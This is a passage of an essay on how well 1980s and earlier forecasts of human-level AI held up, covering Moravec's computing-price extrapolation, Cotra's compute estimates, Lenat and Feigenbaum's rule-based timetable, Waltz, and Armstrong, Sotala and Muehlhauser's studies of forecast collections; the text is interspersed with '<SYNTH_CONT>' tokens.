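Xu's model, though not about the 1980s, fits the choice between rules and networks. Cyc needed people to type in its knowledge, and a computer a thousand times as fast would not have sped up that work. A network trained by backpropagation could use extra computing to become more capable, if it also had more data. Moravec's trend line could lead to human-level AI only if researchers found methods that could use extra computing in this way.

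Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, rather than Moravec's work. Cotra tried to estimate the computing required to train a human-level machine, which was the largest gap in Moravec's method. She used several starting points, including the computing a brain does while a person grows up, the computing needed to train a network the size of a brain, and the computing that evolution did. As Kosoy pointed out, the estimate from a human lifetime implied that AI was very close, while the one from evolution implied a much longer wait. Cotra's range of dates was therefore much wider than Moravec's.

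### Would knowing the right method have helped?

Dan Kagan-Kans profiled Moravec for *New York* magazine in July 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*, he was the first reporter in years to get an interview with Moravec. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that Kagan-Kans asked Moravec whether his 1988 prediction still held. Moravec answered that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer. Moravec now spends time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, spaceships and AI.

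Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that he also admitted he was wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions. He said he had not foreseen networks that develop their abilities from data, or expected networks to reach the level of the Turing test so soon. This agrees with the hand-written programs in *Mind Children* and with his later doubts about neural networks.

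Moravec made the decade's best hardware forecast but expected the wrong kind of software. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, written with the help of AI for an interviewer in April 2026, calls his 1988 forecast of computing prices remarkably accurate and refers to his "vindication". The praise is justified for the prices but premature for human-level AI, since Moravec's dates for it are still ahead. Moravec has said that things are on track, but he is judging his own forecast.

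Lenat and Feigenbaum would have benefited most from knowing in 1988 that backpropagation would prevail. They would have had to withdraw their date, which assumed years of entering knowledge by hand, but they would have had no other date to replace it. Waltz already thought well of backpropagation, and his hardware dates would not have changed.

To get a date from the method, a forecaster also needed to know how much computation the training would take. Suppose Moravec had known in 1988 that a network would write fluent text after 3.15 × 10²³ training operations, the figure for GPT-3. His trend implied that a $10 million computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second in about 2003. That machine would need about 1,000 years for the training. A machine 1,000 times as fast would need about one year. If the speed available for $10 million doubled every two years, it would reach that level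 about 20 years later, in about 2023, three years after GPT-3 appeared.

The agreement is partly luck, since a larger budget or a longer training run would shift the answer by several years. But it suggests that the missing number mattered more than the choice of method. Nobody could have supplied that number in 1988, when the largest networks had a few hundred thousand weights and researchers had not yet measured how performance improves across a wide range of network sizes. GPT-3 was also far from human-level AI, and nobody yet knows the corresponding number for human-level AI.

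Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is an earlier example of someone who judged the methods well but could not date the result. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a 1963 article in which Shannon compared logical, heuristic and neurological approaches to AI. He thought the neurological approach had "a long-range future" but expected little spectacular from it within a decade or two, and he gave no date for human-level AI. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, 23 years after the article.

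### A count of old forecasts

Other writers have looked for patterns in large collections of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and labelled each forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

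Armstrong and Sotala found that expert forecasts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

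They had reasons to expect poor results. People's judgment improves when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but no one gets such feedback about a machine that has never existed. They also distinguished forecasts of steady work from forecasts of new insights. A project manager can estimate steady work fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. A computing trend describes steady work, so forecasters can use it to predict when AI will arrive only if they have shown that no new insight is necessary. They noted that forecasters often skip this step, a gap Yudkowsky later pointed to as well, though they named Waltz's essay among those that used better methods.

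The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it looks. A forecast made in 1988 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted a date less than 24 years ahead. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to be mostly old or short-range. Similar predictions from experts and non-experts also do not show that the predicted dates are wrong.

Reducing a range to one year also discards much of what a careful forecaster said. McCarthy's range was five to 500 years, and taking its midpoint of about 252 years turns an admission of ignorance into a forecast for 2240. The midpoint of Solomonoff's full range for near-human problem solving is 2021, while that of his more likely range is 2009.

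Lenat and Feigenbaum's forecast fits the pattern of predictions set about twenty years ahead, and it failed. Moravec allowed 40 to 50 years, and Waltz allowed almost 30 for the hardware alone. Forecasters who started from an estimate of the brain's computing power had less freedom to choose a convenient date, because the date depended on when the hardware trend would reach that estimate.

### How common optimism was in the 1980s

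Muehlhauser, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI deserved its reputation for repeated overconfidence. He read histories of the field and traced many published forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that after the disappointments of those years few experts discussed such AI as a prospect for the coming decades. He thought the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems for narrow tasks.

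A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but mostly described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In a second article two years later, Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, complained that expert systems largely used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. Researchers who feared inflated hopes coined the phrase "AI winter". Drew McDermott used it at a panel in 1984, while funding was still coming in, to warn colleagues of what might follow.

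No known survey shows what a typical AI researcher expected in 1986. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser knew of no similar survey between then and 2005.

Even famous quotations may be unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and others who had met the reporter said the reporter invented material. Minsky later claimed he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no evidence of this from before 1981.

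Muehlhauser's strongest evidence about the 1980s is that the MIRI collection contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and Waltz made one, all by extrapolating computing power. That count omits at least Solomonoff's 1985 milestones, Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 timetable and Kurzweil's 1990 dates for the Turing test. Muehlhauser himself found forecasts missing from the collection and suspected there were many more.

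Lenat and Feigenbaum's timetable is the most important omission, because Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems. Some of the optimism about explicit knowledge was therefore not commercial, even if most of it was. Muehlhauser's broader conclusion still looks right, because a handful of forecasts in twenty years is very few for a field with thousands of researchers.

### Which forecasts survive

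Muehlhauser also examined who had written the forecasts in a later version of the collection, which had 65 entries. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but a total of 65 leaves only 19. The people who assembled the original collection worked for MIRI, whose co-founder, Yudkowsky, belonged to that group of futurists. Muehlhauser thought that people from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

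AI Impacts set a stricter standard for its list of analyses, requiring both a date and substantial reasoning. Only two of the 21 entries, Solomonoff's and Waltz's, come from 1983 to 1990. *Mind Children* appears only in a remark under a later work by Moravec. According to AI Impacts' summaries, at least 12 of the 21 analyses rely partly on hardware. Requiring a reasoned date favours this method, because forecasters can derive a year almost automatically from the price trend of computing and an estimate of the brain's computing power.

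The AI Impacts list also makes Waltz's forecast look more definite than it was. It gives 2017 for the hardware and perhaps another twenty years for human-level AI, which suggests 2037. But Waltz's twenty years covered only the upbringing of one machine, and he set no date for the scientific work that had to come first.

None of the leading members of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group is on the list. Rumelhart, McClelland, Hinton and Sejnowski argued about what networks could learn, but in their best-known works they did not predict when a network would equal a person. The DARPA panels, which included many active network researchers, also gave no year. Waltz comes closest to being a working connectionist who gave a timetable, although his system was not a neural network.

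Connectionists may have been silent about dates because they expected human-level AI to take very long, because they considered dates unscientific after the embarrassments of the 1960s, or because they were busy with networks that took days to learn a thousand words. Their silence is not evidence that they were pessimistic. But it leaves too little in the surviving record to tell whether people who believed in networks were better at dating human-level AI than people who believed in rules. For 1983 to 1990, the comparison is largely between Waltz, on the network side, and Lenat and Feigenbaum, on the rules side.
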